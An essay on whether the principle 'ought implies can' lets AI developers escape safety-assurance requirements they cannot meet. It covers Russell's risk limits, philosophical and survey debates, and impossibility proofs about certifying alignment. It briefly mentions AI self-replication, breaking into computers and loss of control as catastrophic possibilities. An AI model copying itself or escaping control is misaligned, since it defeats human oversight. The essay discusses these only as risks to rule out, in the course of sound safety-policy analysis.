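# Ought Implies Can and Unmeetable AI Safety Obligations

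## What is in dispute when an AI safety requirement is said to be impossible?

"Ought implies can" is the moral principle that an agent has an obligation to do something only if the agent is able to do it. Philosophers usually illustrate it with small cases, such as a debtor who has no money left, but it is now also used in arguments about artificial intelligence. Many AI researchers and industry leaders think that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. One proposed remedy is a rule that developers must show a system to be safe before they release it. By several accounts, developers do not know how to do this. Some people infer that such a rule cannot bind anyone, since it requires the impossible, while others infer that nobody should build the systems.

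### The principle and the two arguments

Philosophers usually credit ought implies can to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. In *Religion Within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* Kant reasoned that if the moral law commands us to become better human beings now, then we must be capable of becoming better. With O(A) for "A is obligatory" and ◇A for "A is possible", the principle is

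O(A) → ◇A

and by ordinary logic it is equivalent to its contrapositive,

¬◇A → ¬O(A)

or, in words: if you cannot do A, you have no duty to do A. Arguments about AI use this negative form. Much of its appeal comes from a thought about blame, that it is unfair to hold people to account for what they cannot control. Some philosophers reject the principle, but the two arguments below would conflict even if everyone accepted it.

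An obligation lapses when it stops binding because the agent cannot meet it. The argument for lapse goes like this:

1. The developer cannot give the required assurance that its system is safe.
2. Nobody has an obligation to do the impossible.
3. So the developer has no obligation to give the assurance.
4. So the requirement lapses, and the developer may go on building.

The argument for refraining starts from the same place:

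1. The developer cannot give the required assurance that its system is safe.
2. Building such a system without that assurance is wrong.
3. So the developer must not build it.

The two sides agree that safety is hard to assure but disagree about what follows from that, so more evidence of the difficulty will not decide between them. For example, a new proof that nobody can predict what a large neural network will do would support both sides equally.

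In the argument for lapse, ought implies can supports the reasoning only up to line 3. Line 4 needs further support, because it moves from the absence of a duty to give the assurance to a permission to build, which is a different act. The argument for refraining does not use the principle but is compatible with it, since someone can hold that nobody is obliged to do the impossible and that the developer must stop, as long as stopping is possible. This argument depends on the moral premise that building without assurance is wrong, and a defender of lapse will want a reason to accept that premise.

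The argument for refraining concludes that there is a duty not to build or deploy a system whose required assurance is missing. How strong this duty is remains open. Philosophers call an obligation pro tanto (Latin for "to that extent") when it has real weight but other considerations can outweigh it. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, you may break the promise to drive an injured stranger to the hospital, though you still owe the friend an explanation. If the duty to refrain is pro tanto, a developer could admit the duty but claim that something outweighs it. The developer would then have to say what outweighs it and why that justifies the risk to everybody else, which a developer who relies on lapse never has to do.

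### What the requirement asks for

An assurance requirement is a demand that a developer show, to a stated level of confidence, that an AI system will not cause catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for one in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), a submission to a United States Senate forum. He argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as makers of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines already must. He conceded that "safe" is too vague to serve as a legal test, and proposed as a minimum that developers prove a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself onto other computers, breaking into them, or divulging classified information relevant to national security. Russell called these conditions necessary but not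 sufficient, since a system that met them could still do harm in other ways.

He later proposed a number for this demand in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast interview. He said that society tolerates a one-in-a-million chance per year that a nuclear plant melts down, and that the best plants reach one in ten million. Extinction is far worse than a meltdown, so the limit for AI ought to be stricter. He took as a lower bound the natural risk of extinction from events such as asteroid impacts, very roughly one in 500 million per year. He settled on a limit between the two, one in 100 million per year, for extinction or loss of control over AI.

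He compared this limit with the 25 percent chance of extinction that he attributes to heads of AI companies, and concluded that the systems must become millions of times safer. The comparison is rough, since the 25 percent is not a yearly rate. But spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 2.8 percent a year, still nearly three million times the limit. Russell also objects that the 25 percent is a guess, made without any calculation by people who do not understand how their own systems work.

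Nuclear operators calculate their risk and show that they meet their limit with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given use. Russell describes a large mathematical analysis of a plant's components and backups, alongside monitors, warning lights and operating procedures. He recalls that the estimated risk of a meltdown began at around one in 10,000 per year and that operators cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over the decades, redoing the analysis at each stage.

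A safety case for an AI system would need other materials. These might include experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to have bad aims, to learn how such aims arise and whether tests detect them. They might also include monitors that watch the system while it runs, and restrictions to contain it if it misbehaves. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, disagree about how much safety such a case could show. A pessimist can point out that present estimates of the risk are mostly rough guesses in the double digits, nothing like what people expect from a bridge. A more hopeful view is that, with expensive precautions, a developer could make a case that the risk is one to five percent, even for a very powerful system whose internal workings remain opaque. That risk would be far too high in any other branch of engineering,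 but one might still accept it if a major war were about to break out.

So the premise the two arguments share may be true of one requirement and false of another. The same developer might be able to support "below five percent" but have no support for "below one in 100 million per year".

### The industry's reply, and Russell's answer

Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to other safety researchers, said he hears one narrative "over and over again" from the industry. According to this narrative, companies find it too difficult to comply with any regulation that requires a high-confidence statement about safety, so if governments insist on one, the companies will fail to comply and China will take over the world. He gave a shorter version on *The Diary Of A CEO*, in which companies respond to his proposed limit by saying that they do not know how to show such a thing, so there cannot be such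 a rule.

Russell names no company in either place, and he is a critic of the industry, so this is an opponent's wording. A company's lawyer would probably say something milder, for instance that legislators should not enact a standard nobody can meet. One can accept that point about good lawmaking without thinking that the company is morally free to carry on. Still, the step from "we do not know how" to "there can be no rule" is the argument for lapse in everyday language. The remark about China is a separate argument about the burden of compliance, and it would apply equally to a rule that companies could meet slowly and at great expense.

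In the 2024 talk, Russell answers that the companies are responsible for the difficulty, because they chose a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements. He illustrates this with a mock history of aviation in which engineers give up on winged machines and breed larger and larger birds until the birds can carry passengers. The regulator declines to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress and get the rules abolished. The story is meant to show that the safety standard was fine and that the mistake was choosing birds. So Russell accepts the shared premise only for the present kind of AI, large networks that developers train and do not understand. He thinks researchers could build other kinds out of parts they can analyze, and could then give the assurance.

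In an earlier interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, Russell had already said that a company that cannot get its system to follow the regulations "can't release the system". The rules under discussion were more modest, such as a ban on chatbots giving medical advice to the public without a license. Developers complain that it is very hard to stop a system from doing a particular thing. Russell called this a lame excuse, since nobody would accept it from the operator of a nuclear plant who found it hard to keep the plant from exploding. He also mentioned new Chinese regulations that required AI systems to output true information. Language models cannot guarantee that, so some observers took the regulations to ban them. Someone who thinks unmeetable obligations lapse would have concluded instead that the requirement did not apply.

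Russell gave a sharper version of the nuclear comparison in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), a conversation published for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He imagined a person who plans to build a power station by heaping up enriched uranium but has no idea how to prevent an explosion that would kill everyone within 100 miles. He said AI companies are in the same position and should "stop, until you can figure out what happens if you succeed".

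The uranium heap gives less support than it seems to for the premise that building without assurance is wrong. The builder lacks an assurance of safety, but we also have excellent evidence that the heap is dangerous, so we cannot tell from the example which of the two makes the project wrong. With advanced AI, assurance can be missing without such clear evidence of danger, because people who agree that nobody has proved the systems safe disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Medicines, which Russell also mentions, are a better comparison. A regulator will keep a new drug off the market if its maker has not shown it to be safe, even without proof that it does harm, so in that field, at least, missing assurance is reason enough to withhold permission.

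### The driver without brakes

Suppose a driver's brakes fail and can't be repaired, because the manufacturer has closed and nobody makes the part any more. Drivers have a duty to keep their brakes in working order, but this driver cannot. If "ought" implies "can", the driver has no duty to repair the brakes, and it would be silly to scold them for not doing so. Still, hardly anyone would say that the driver may now drive the car.

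Drivers need brakes to protect other people on the road, and those people still need that protection when a spare part is unavailable. The driver's inability to repair the brakes removes the duty to repair them. The duty not to drive without brakes remains, because the driver can still meet it by keeping the car in the garage. In the driver's case, the argument for lapse holds up to line 3, but line 4 does not follow. Anyone who thinks line 4 does follow for an AI developer has to identify a difference between the developer and the driver.

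One possible difference is that the developer, unlike the driver, cannot stay in the garage. If the brakes fail halfway down a mountain, "Do not drive without brakes" is useless advice, and the most that anyone can ask of the driver is to steer well and sound the horn. Some heads of AI companies seem to see themselves in this position. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels relates Russell's view that they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. A chief executive who held back the next system until researchers had solved the problem of control would lose the investors and then the job, and no good would come of it. According to Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said that they want to stop, but will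 do so only if everyone else agrees to. Taken at face value, this shows that stopping alone would be damaging and perhaps pointless, but not that it is impossible. The brakes case does not settle whether it is, since nobody was pushing the driver out of the garage.

The other possible difference is how much is lost by not going ahead. If a neighbor is bleeding to death and the road to the hospital is flat and empty, many people would say that the driver should go, slowly, even without brakes. The duty not to drive without brakes is then pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and a developer may say the same of the duty to refrain. Leaving a car parked deprives one household of its outings, but a safety requirement that no present developer can meet would hold up a whole technology. Russell himself, in his 2024 talk, put the cash value of artificial general intelligence,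 meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities across the board, at 15 quadrillion dollars or more. The possible harm is larger too. A car without brakes endangers the people on one road, whereas Russell's limit of one in 100 million applies to the chance that everyone dies or that humans lose control for good.

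## Does an obligation require the ability to meet it?

The argument for lapse assumes that ought implies can. *A Logic of Inability* (2026), a paper on the formal logic of what agents cannot do, also mentions in its first paragraph, without arguing for it, that inability to comply with a norm cancels the obligation to comply. Yet philosophers have argued over the principle for more than half a century, and since 2015 several teams have run experiments to find out whether ordinary people accept it. Whether the principle is true depends partly on what it means.

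### A precise version

Peter Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version in which every word has a fixed meaning. For any agent, any act A and any time t:

If an agent has at time t an objective, pro tanto obligation to do A, then the agent has at t both the ability and the opportunity to do A.

He takes this to hold because of the concepts involved, in the way that being someone's uncle entails being male.

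An objective obligation depends on the facts of the agent's situation rather than on what the agent has good reason to believe. If all the evidence favors a drug that will in fact kill the patient, the doctor has an objective obligation not to prescribe it, though nobody would blame a doctor who did. Because the principle covers pro tanto obligations, which can be outweighed, an agent who cannot do A does not have even a weak duty to do it.

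Ability covers skill, physical capacity and know-how. A weak chess player is able to beat a strong one, even though success is unlikely. People who cannot bring themselves to reach into a cesspool for a wallet are still able to do it, even if doing it would kill them. But a person who never learned chess is unable to play, even if they might move the pieces through a legal game by luck. Opportunity depends on circumstances. For example, you cannot beat an opponent who refuses to play. This sense of "cannot" is therefore fairly narrow. A company can stop even if stopping would bankrupt it, but it may be unable to show that its system is safe if it has no idea how.

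The principle also links an obligation to the ability you have at the same time. Suppose you have an evening appointment and miss the noon flight that would have got you there. You had a duty to keep the appointment that morning, when you still could. After missing the flight you cannot keep it, so by the principle you no longer have the duty. The principle does not settle whether you did something wrong by missing the flight.

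### The argument from reasons

Vranas derives the principle from three premises:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do A, the agent has a reason to do A.
2. If an agent has a reason to do A, then doing A is a potential action of that agent.
3. If doing A is a potential action of an agent, then the agent can do A.

The argument is valid, and its first and last lines are hard to dispute. Hardly anyone thinks you could have a duty to do something and no reason at all to do it, and line 3 just defines "potential action". (Lifting a truck with your bare hands is conceivable, but it isn't a potential action of yours.) Vranas admits that line 2 may be more controversial than the principle itself, though to him it sounds almost like a tautology. He reasons that since reasons for belief concern things one might believe, reasons for action must concern things one might do.

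People often talk as though line 2 were false. A woman whose father is dying abroad may say that she has every reason to be at his bedside, even though no flights are running that day. A defender of line 2 can answer that she has reason to wish she were there, and reason to do whatever would get her there sooner, but no reason to do something she can't do. That description is sensible, but only someone who already thinks that moral demands end where ability ends will feel forced to accept it. Those who doubt the principle will doubt line 2 on the same grounds, so the argument shows where the two sides disagree more than it settles which is right.

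### Advice and excuses

Much of the principle's appeal comes from the thought that you don't help someone who asks for advice by naming something you know they cannot do. Darren Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, quotes a well-known version by the philosopher R. M. Hare. A gale is driving a sailor onto the French shore, and the sailor cannot control whether the boat lands there. The sailor might ask "Shall I land in France?" as a request for a prediction, but not as a question about what to do. Hare thought that this also rules out asking whether one ought to land there.

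Opponents can reply that morality may at some point have no advice left to give. Vranas's paper opens with a dialogue between a professor and a student who went to the movies instead of writing an essay. The professor says that morality would have given the student very useful advice the day before. By the morning of the deadline it has none left, and the professor does not see this as a defect in morality.

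The argument from excuses begins with cases like one by David Copp, which Bradley also discusses. Aurelia sees a man drowning, but sharks would attack her before she reached him. She cannot save him, and this seems enough to show that morality doesn't require her to. But someone who offers an excuse normally concedes that they didn't do something they should have done. When Aurelia says "I'm sorry, I couldn't get past the sharks", she might mean that she had no duty, or that she had one and shouldn't be blamed for not fulfilling it. The case clearly shows that inability can remove blame, but it is less clear that inability also removes the duty.

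Bradley thinks that both sides are partly right, because the meaning of "ought" changes with the conversation. On a standard theory in linguistics, "Aurelia ought to save him" means that she saves him in the best of the possibilities the speakers are considering. Ought implies can then holds in a conversation if she can bring about each of those best possibilities. People who are deciding what to do or giving advice consider only what the agent can do, so the principle holds for them. People who are stating an ideal also consider things the agent can't do, so Aurelia, helpless on the beach, can truly say "I ought to save him, but I can't get past the sharks". The principle also holds in conversations about blame, except where the agent is to blame for the inability.

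He concludes that philosophers cannot in general use "ought implies can" as a premise without first saying which "ought" they mean. This seems the most plausible reading of the examples, but it leaves the principle with less force than its defenders want. When we deliberate, we set aside everything the agent cannot do before we ask what is best, so the answer is always something the agent can do. This gives no independent reason to withdraw a demand made for another purpose.

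### Does "ought" only suggest "can"?

Other philosophers think the link between "ought" and "can" is weaker than entailment. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that "ought" suggests "can" by conversational implicature, meaning that the speaker conveys it without strictly saying it. In the same way, "some of the guests have left" suggests that some are still here, although it would be true if everyone had gone. Hare held that "ought" presupposes "can". "Taylor ought to help his mother" takes for granted that he can help her, just as "the King of France is wise" takes for granted that France has a king.

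If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, a developer's inability to give the assurance would make it odd or pointless to say that the developer ought to give it, but the statement could still be true. This would undermine the argument that the obligation lapses.

Alex King rejects both proposals in *‘Ought Implies Can’*. A presupposition normally survives when we negate the sentence: "My cat is on the mat" and "My cat isn't on the mat" both take for granted that I have a cat. But if I say it isn't true that Taylor ought to help his mother, I don't take for granted that he can. I may be denying that he ought to help because he can't, since he was in the same accident as her and can't get out of bed. If ability were a presupposition, the right response to "Taylor should help her" would be puzzlement rather than a plain "no", as when someone mentions a cat you didn't know they had.

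Against the conversational view, King argues that speakers can cancel an implicature ("some of the guests have left, in fact all of them") but cannot freely cancel the inference from "ought" to "can". People also rely on the principle when they aren't talking to anybody, for example when they privately cross things they cannot do off their list. And they typically reason from "cannot" to "no obligation", which a theory about what speakers convey by saying "ought" does little to explain.

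The claim about canceling is open to doubt, because some people do cancel. A participant in one of the experiments described below wrote, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to". The point about private thought is harder to answer. These arguments don't show that the principle is true, and King doesn't think it is. The conclusion is only that those who give up the principle should not expect facts about conversation to replace it.

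### Agents who did nothing wrong

Suppose a debtor has the money to repay a loan due at 9:00, but a thief steals the money at 8:50. Opponents of the principle that ought implies can say that at 8:55 the debtor still has an obligation to repay the loan by 9:00, since a robbery doesn't cancel a debt.

Vranas answers that the obligation expires at ten to nine and that new ones take its place, such as a duty to repay as soon as possible, perhaps with interest. He points out that everyone must accept that the original obligation expires eventually, because after nine nobody has a duty to do anything by nine. The two sides therefore disagree only about whether it persists for the ten minutes before nine.

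To show that an obligation can expire before its deadline, Vranas imagines that you borrowed a rare book from a friend and promised to return it by nine, but lost it abroad. At half past eight someone offers you the only other copy in existence at a price you can easily afford, and your friend would be nearly as happy with it. Clearly you now have an obligation to buy the second copy and give it to her. If you also still had the obligation to return the first copy, you would have to deliver both by nine, and Vranas thinks it evident that you don't. An opponent might reply that you still owe your friend her own book, and that this is exactly why you have to buy her the other one. Vranas claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, and even that seems to depend on whether the reader shares his intuition that you don't have to deliver both books.

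Companies are often obliged to bring about a result, no matter which person does it. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, describes a chief accountant who must make sure that somebody files a tax return by five o'clock, but needn't file it personally. An assistant is about to file it at 4:55 when the company's network crashes. Vranas extends the principle that ought implies can to such cases, so that a result can be obligatory only while it is still open whether it will come about. An assurance requirement has the same form, since a regulator wants a sound safety case and doesn't mind who writes it.

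Some duties come with a role. Richard Feldman, whom Bradley cites, observes that teachers ought to explain things clearly and parents ought to take care of their children, but that incompetent teachers and incapable parents may be unable to do so. These duties seem to set a standard for the role, which stays the same even if a particular person fails to meet it. Bradley's distinction handles these cases well, because someone can state the standard for teachers without advising any particular teacher.

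Peter Graham's *"Ought" and Ability* (2011) objects to the principle that "ought" implies "can" by considering when force is permissible. In one such case, a surgeon is about to kill a healthy patient to transplant the organs into five others. Through no fault of his own, he has a compulsion and cannot stop himself. You can stop him only by killing him. Many people think that you may, even though the surgeon and the five will then die and only the patient will live. Graham's explanation is that the surgeon would be acting wrongly. If so, the surgeon has an obligation to refrain even though he cannot.

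A defender of the principle can reply that we may also use force against people who are doing no wrong, such as a sleepwalker with a knife. On this account, the patient's right not to be killed justifies the force, and the surgeon need not be breaching any duty. But a right against someone usually comes with a duty on that person's part, so the defender has to explain how the patient can have a right against a surgeon who has no matching duty. Graham's case has more bearing on AI than the debtor's because it concerns an agent that cannot refrain from something dangerous. If he is right, even a developer that truly could not stop would have a duty to stop.

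### Legal duties

Courts sometimes hold people to standards they may be unable to meet. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a man of below-average intelligence put a hayrick at the edge of his land, and it caught fire and burned down his neighbor's house. He argued that the court should not hold his limited intelligence against him, but the court judged him by the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. Wilmot-Smith (2023), in *Law, 'Ought', and 'Can'*, argues that legal obligation does not imply ability, and that allowing impossible obligations makes a legal system better. In reply to the objection that impossible duties are useless because they cannot guide anyone, he argues that tailoring every duty to each person's capacities would make the law a worse guide, because nobody could easily tell what the duties were. An insurer, for example, would have to find out after every car accident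 what that driver was capable of at that moment.

Samuel Kahn, in *Legal Obligation and Ability*, objects that guidance is only one reason for keeping legal duties within people's abilities. Another is that the state enforces the law by coercion, and nobody can coerce a person into doing the impossible. He also complains that Wilmot-Smith counts the convenience of insurers and courts but leaves out the driver and the hayrick owner, who get no guidance from a duty they cannot fulfill. And the tailored system need not be so cumbersome, because a court could presume normal abilities and let the defendant prove otherwise.

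The hayrick is a poor example of inability. As Kahn notes, the man was clearly able to move it, and the only question was whether the danger should have occurred to him. Kahn also argues that even if impossible duties improved the law, that would not refute the moral principle. This seems right, because a legislature's reasons for preferring uniform and predictable rules have little to do with what a person morally owes. But the legal question still matters for AI. If Wilmot-Smith is correct, a statute could impose a limit like Russell's one in 100 million per year on every developer, and it would bind even those who cannot show that they meet it.

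### What ordinary people say

If the principle is true because of what "ought" means, competent speakers should follow it. Buckwalter and Turri tested this in eight experiments with online participants in the United States (*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, 2015). Each experiment had between 41 and 164 participants, about 40 per condition. In the first, 80 people read that Walter has promised to pick up Brown at the airport but is unable to because of a car accident or clinical depression, depending on the version. They then chose one of four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the accident version, 80 percent chose "obligated but not able", as did 88 percent in the depression version.

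Other stories gave similar results. When a bystander with suddenly paralyzed legs sees a girl drowning, 88 percent said that he ought to save her and is unable to. The figure was 95 percent both when his legs had been paralyzed since birth and when no human being could have swum fast enough to save her.

People judged blame differently from obligation. In the last experiment, 79 people read about Walter's car accident, and half of them answered a question about blame instead of obligation. Of those asked about obligation, 85 percent said he was obligated but unable, while 97 percent of those asked about blame said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that ordinary morality contains the principle "blame implies can", and that philosophers may have mistaken it for "ought implies can".

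They also asked some participants about legal obligation, and 74 percent said that a paralyzed bystander had no legal obligation to save the girl. But 61 percent said the same of a bystander who could swim, so this is weak evidence about whether people think legal duties depend on ability.

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, in *Does ought imply can?* (2017), suspected that participants chose "obligated but not able" because it summarizes the plot, in which Walter first has an obligation and then has an accident. They gave 123 people the airport story with differently worded answers. With the original wording, 88 percent chose "obligated but not able". With the two halves of the sentence reversed, 47.5 percent chose the equivalent answer. When the options were "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", only 5 percent said he was obligated. In a follow-up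 with 43 people, the researchers asked those who had picked "obligated but not able" whether they meant that Walter is still obligated after the accident. Of the 31 whose answers were analyzed, 23 said no.

They then reran four of the stories with clearer questions and small changes to the plots. The table shows the share of participants who said the duty remains.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
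|---|---|---|
| After a car accident, a man cannot keep his promise | 80% | under 1% (of 127) |
| A paralyzed playground worker cannot remove broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% (of 86) |
| A lifeguard cannot reach both swimmers | 93% | 21% (of 42) |
| A suddenly paralyzed bystander cannot save a girl | 88% | 27% (of 41) |

The researchers removed the "because" and "even if" clauses for half of the playground group to check whether the word "because" had prompted people's answers, and it made almost no difference. Their other explanation, that people meant "obligated until the accident", cannot apply to a man whose legs have been paralyzed since birth, and they did not rerun that story. The share who say that the duty remains also rises with the stakes. Kurthy and colleagues attribute much of this to misreading, since some participants thought the paralysis was fear that the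 man could overcome, and others meant that he ought to try. A few, however, clearly thought that he still had the obligation.

In all these stories the agent is unlucky. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, varied blame and kept the inability the same. Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until it is too late. Participants read both versions and rated, from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that, as of 11:45, Adams still ought to keep the appointment. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, report that 68 percent denied this when the car broke down, while 60 percent affirmed it when Adams stayed at home. The breakdown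 figure is much closer to Kurthy and colleagues' results than to Buckwalter and Turri's.

In a second experiment, which used only the breakdown, judgments about what Adams ought to do correlated with judgments of blame (0.24) but not with judgments of ability (0.07). But when Kurthy and colleagues reanalyzed the data from a third experiment, "ought" judgments correlated with ability as well (0.32). These correlations cover only people who already agreed that the agent couldn't do it, so their ability judgments differed only in how strongly they agreed. The correlations are therefore weak evidence either way.

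In what appears to be the most recent replication, *Intentional Inaction, Blame, and Obligation*, Kyle Thompson repeated part of the study by Chituc and colleagues, but had participants think aloud while they answered and interviewed them afterward. Schwitzgebel (2022), who supervised Thompson's doctorate, reports the results in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods*. In the main story, a man deliberately dawdles at home until he can no longer meet his friend at the movies by six. As in the earlier study, participants tended to agree that he ought to be there by six. In conversation, though, almost 90 percent turned out to respect the principle that ought implies can. Some meant that he ought to try, and others that he should have left at a quarter to six.

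In the comments under Schwitzgebel's article, John Turri asked how many separate lines of evidence count against the principle and how many of them the interviews affect. The question is fair because Thompson interviewed people about only one group of related stories. Nobody seems to have interviewed people about the story of the man paralyzed since birth.

### What a survey can settle

Henne and colleagues defend the use of surveys by comparing "ought" and "can" with "bachelor" and "male". If "bachelor" entails "male", competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will deny that Pat is a bachelor. If most of them called Pat a bachelor, we would conclude that there is no such entailment. Likewise, if most competent speakers say that Pat ought to do something they know Pat cannot do, we should conclude that "ought" does not entail "can".

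The test is reasonable, but as Vranas stresses, people can miss an entailment that takes some thought to see. The test also requires us to know which "ought" the participants had in mind. Henne and colleagues reply that philosophers who use a special "ought" of their own should explain it, and that theories built on it won't address the questions other people care about. That is a good answer to someone who invents a technical term, but not to Bradley, whose "ought" of deliberation is an everyday one. Turri himself later drew a similar division in *How Ought Exceeds but Implies Can* (2017). On his theory, "ought" both describes people's responsibilities and encourages people to fulfill them, and only the encouragement depends on ability. Two experiments supported the theory.

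Taken together, the surveys make it unlikely that the everyday word "ought" entails "can" in all its uses. They are much weaker evidence of how many people reject the principle, since a change of wording can move the figure from 88 percent to 5. And they can't establish whether people have a duty to do something they are unable to do. Henne and colleagues find it hard to see why the principle would be true if it isn't true by virtue of its concepts, but "slavery is wrong" isn't true by definition either. Someone could hold, as a moral view and not as a claim about English, that it is unfair to demand the impossible, and could keep that view regardless of future survey results.

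### What this means for the argument for lapse

If ought implies can is false, the argument for lapse fails at its second line, that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. The developer still owes the assurance, just as the robbed debtor still owes the money, though perhaps nobody should blame the developer for failing to give it. The argument also fails if "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation, without implying it.

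On Bradley's view, it matters who is speaking and why. An engineer planning the week has no use for an instruction to produce a proof that nobody knows how to produce. A regulator who states what a system must have before release is not advising the engineer how to spend the week, so the engineer's inability to produce the proof doesn't make the regulator's statement false.

Suppose instead that Vranas is right, and that the developer is unable, in his sense, to give the assurance. Then the developer has no obligation to give it, but the argument's last step, that the developer may build, still needs separate support. Vranas's defense of the principle provides none, and his treatment of the debtor counts against the step. When the duty to repay by nine expires, other duties replace it, and the debtor may not spend next month's wages as if there had never been a loan. A defender of lapse has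 to explain why no other duties arise when a developer cannot give the assurance.

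## In what sense can an AI safety requirement not be met?

The argument for lapse starts from the premise that the developer cannot give the required assurance. A developer who says this might mean any of five things:

1. Logic or mathematics rules it out.
2. Nobody knows how to do it yet.
3. There isn't enough time to do it before a given date.
4. One company cannot do it without help.
5. It would cost more than the company is willing to pay.

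Even if ought implies can, not all of these would cancel an obligation. On Vranas's version, an agent must have both the ability and the opportunity to meet an obligation, so lacking either cancels it, but unwillingness does not. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) propose that an action is feasible for you if you would have a reasonable chance of success if you tried. Someone with no medical training who tried to operate on a brain would almost certainly fail, so the operation is not feasible for them. A father who is too lazy to get up for his daughter's hockey game is also very unlikely to be there, but he would get there if he tried, so going is feasible for him. Brennan and Southwood apply the test to companies and governments as well as to individuals.

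### Proofs that nobody can certify every system

Several recent papers argue that mathematics limits what anyone can certify about AI. Many of them build on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard.

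*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that reads programs before they run and must refuse any that would ever perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. No checkable set of rules can clear every harmless program of this sort.

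But the gatekeeper can reject the Goldbach program. A developer needs only one system that it can show to be safe, not a method that approves every safe system. Pérez-Acle stresses that the theorem gives no probability of harm, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the problem arises in programs designed to cause it rather than in typical ones. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI from parts they have already proved safe, or pass every output through a filter that replaces bad outputs with a harmless one. They admit that the hard part is defining a bad output.

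Systems that rewrite themselves are harder to certify. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that one can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, though the check may take impossibly long. But no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. A developer could avoid this problem by forbidding such changes, but in Gumbau Mezquita's terms the system would then no longer be general.

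Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, surveys these and similar results and concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, but grants that the results concern the worst case and that some restricted systems may be easy to check. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, such impossibility results hold even if we tolerate a small error rate. If so, a developer could not escape them just by settling for "almost certainly safe", but would have to build a system to which the conditions don't apply.

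### A proof about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no AI developer can fully specify what counts as harm. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the correct classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let H(O) be its entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about the answer before we consult any rules. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty a specification I removes. Young's theorem is that

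I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. The proof has two steps. Harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would settle every case, which contradicts the first step.

By standard information theory, the difference between the two quantities is the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification:

H(O) − I(O; I) = H(O | I)

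This is zero exactly when the specification settles every case. So the theorem amounts to the claim that some cases stay unsettled. Young's only ground for this is that harm is external, which is not enough. If you toss a coin and write the result on a card, the coin is external to the card, yet the card removes all uncertainty about how the coin landed. Young must also assume that nobody can write down the facts about harm as we can write down the result of a coin toss.

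That assumption is plausible. Young describes a medical system that must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. Suppose the uncertainty over 1,000 such cases is 0.8 bits per case and the system's predictions capture 0.4, leaving a gap of 0.4 bits. The mathematics adds little here, because we could have guessed from the disagreement alone that no rulebook would satisfy everyone.

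An assurance requirement also doesn't need a complete definition of harm. A specification could leave every dispute about triage open and still classify human extinction as harm. It could also be overcautious and forbid many harmless things along with the catastrophic ones. Russell's minimum conditions, such as a ban on AI systems copying themselves to other computers, work like this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests a workable starting definition, on which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Someone still has to choose the default, and as Großmann notes, any resulting guarantee depends on an accurate model of the world. Young doesn't conclude that safety is impossible, and recommends building systems that operate safely despite incomplete specifications.

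### Yampolskiy, and who asks for certainty

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that humans cannot control advanced AI. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he collects arguments and evidence from several fields that full control is impossible, and points out that nobody has formally shown it to be possible. According to SciTechDaily, his literature review found no proof that humans can safely control AI. But the lack of such a proof doesn't show that control is impossible, just as the lack of a proof of Goldbach's conjecture doesn't show that the conjecture is false.

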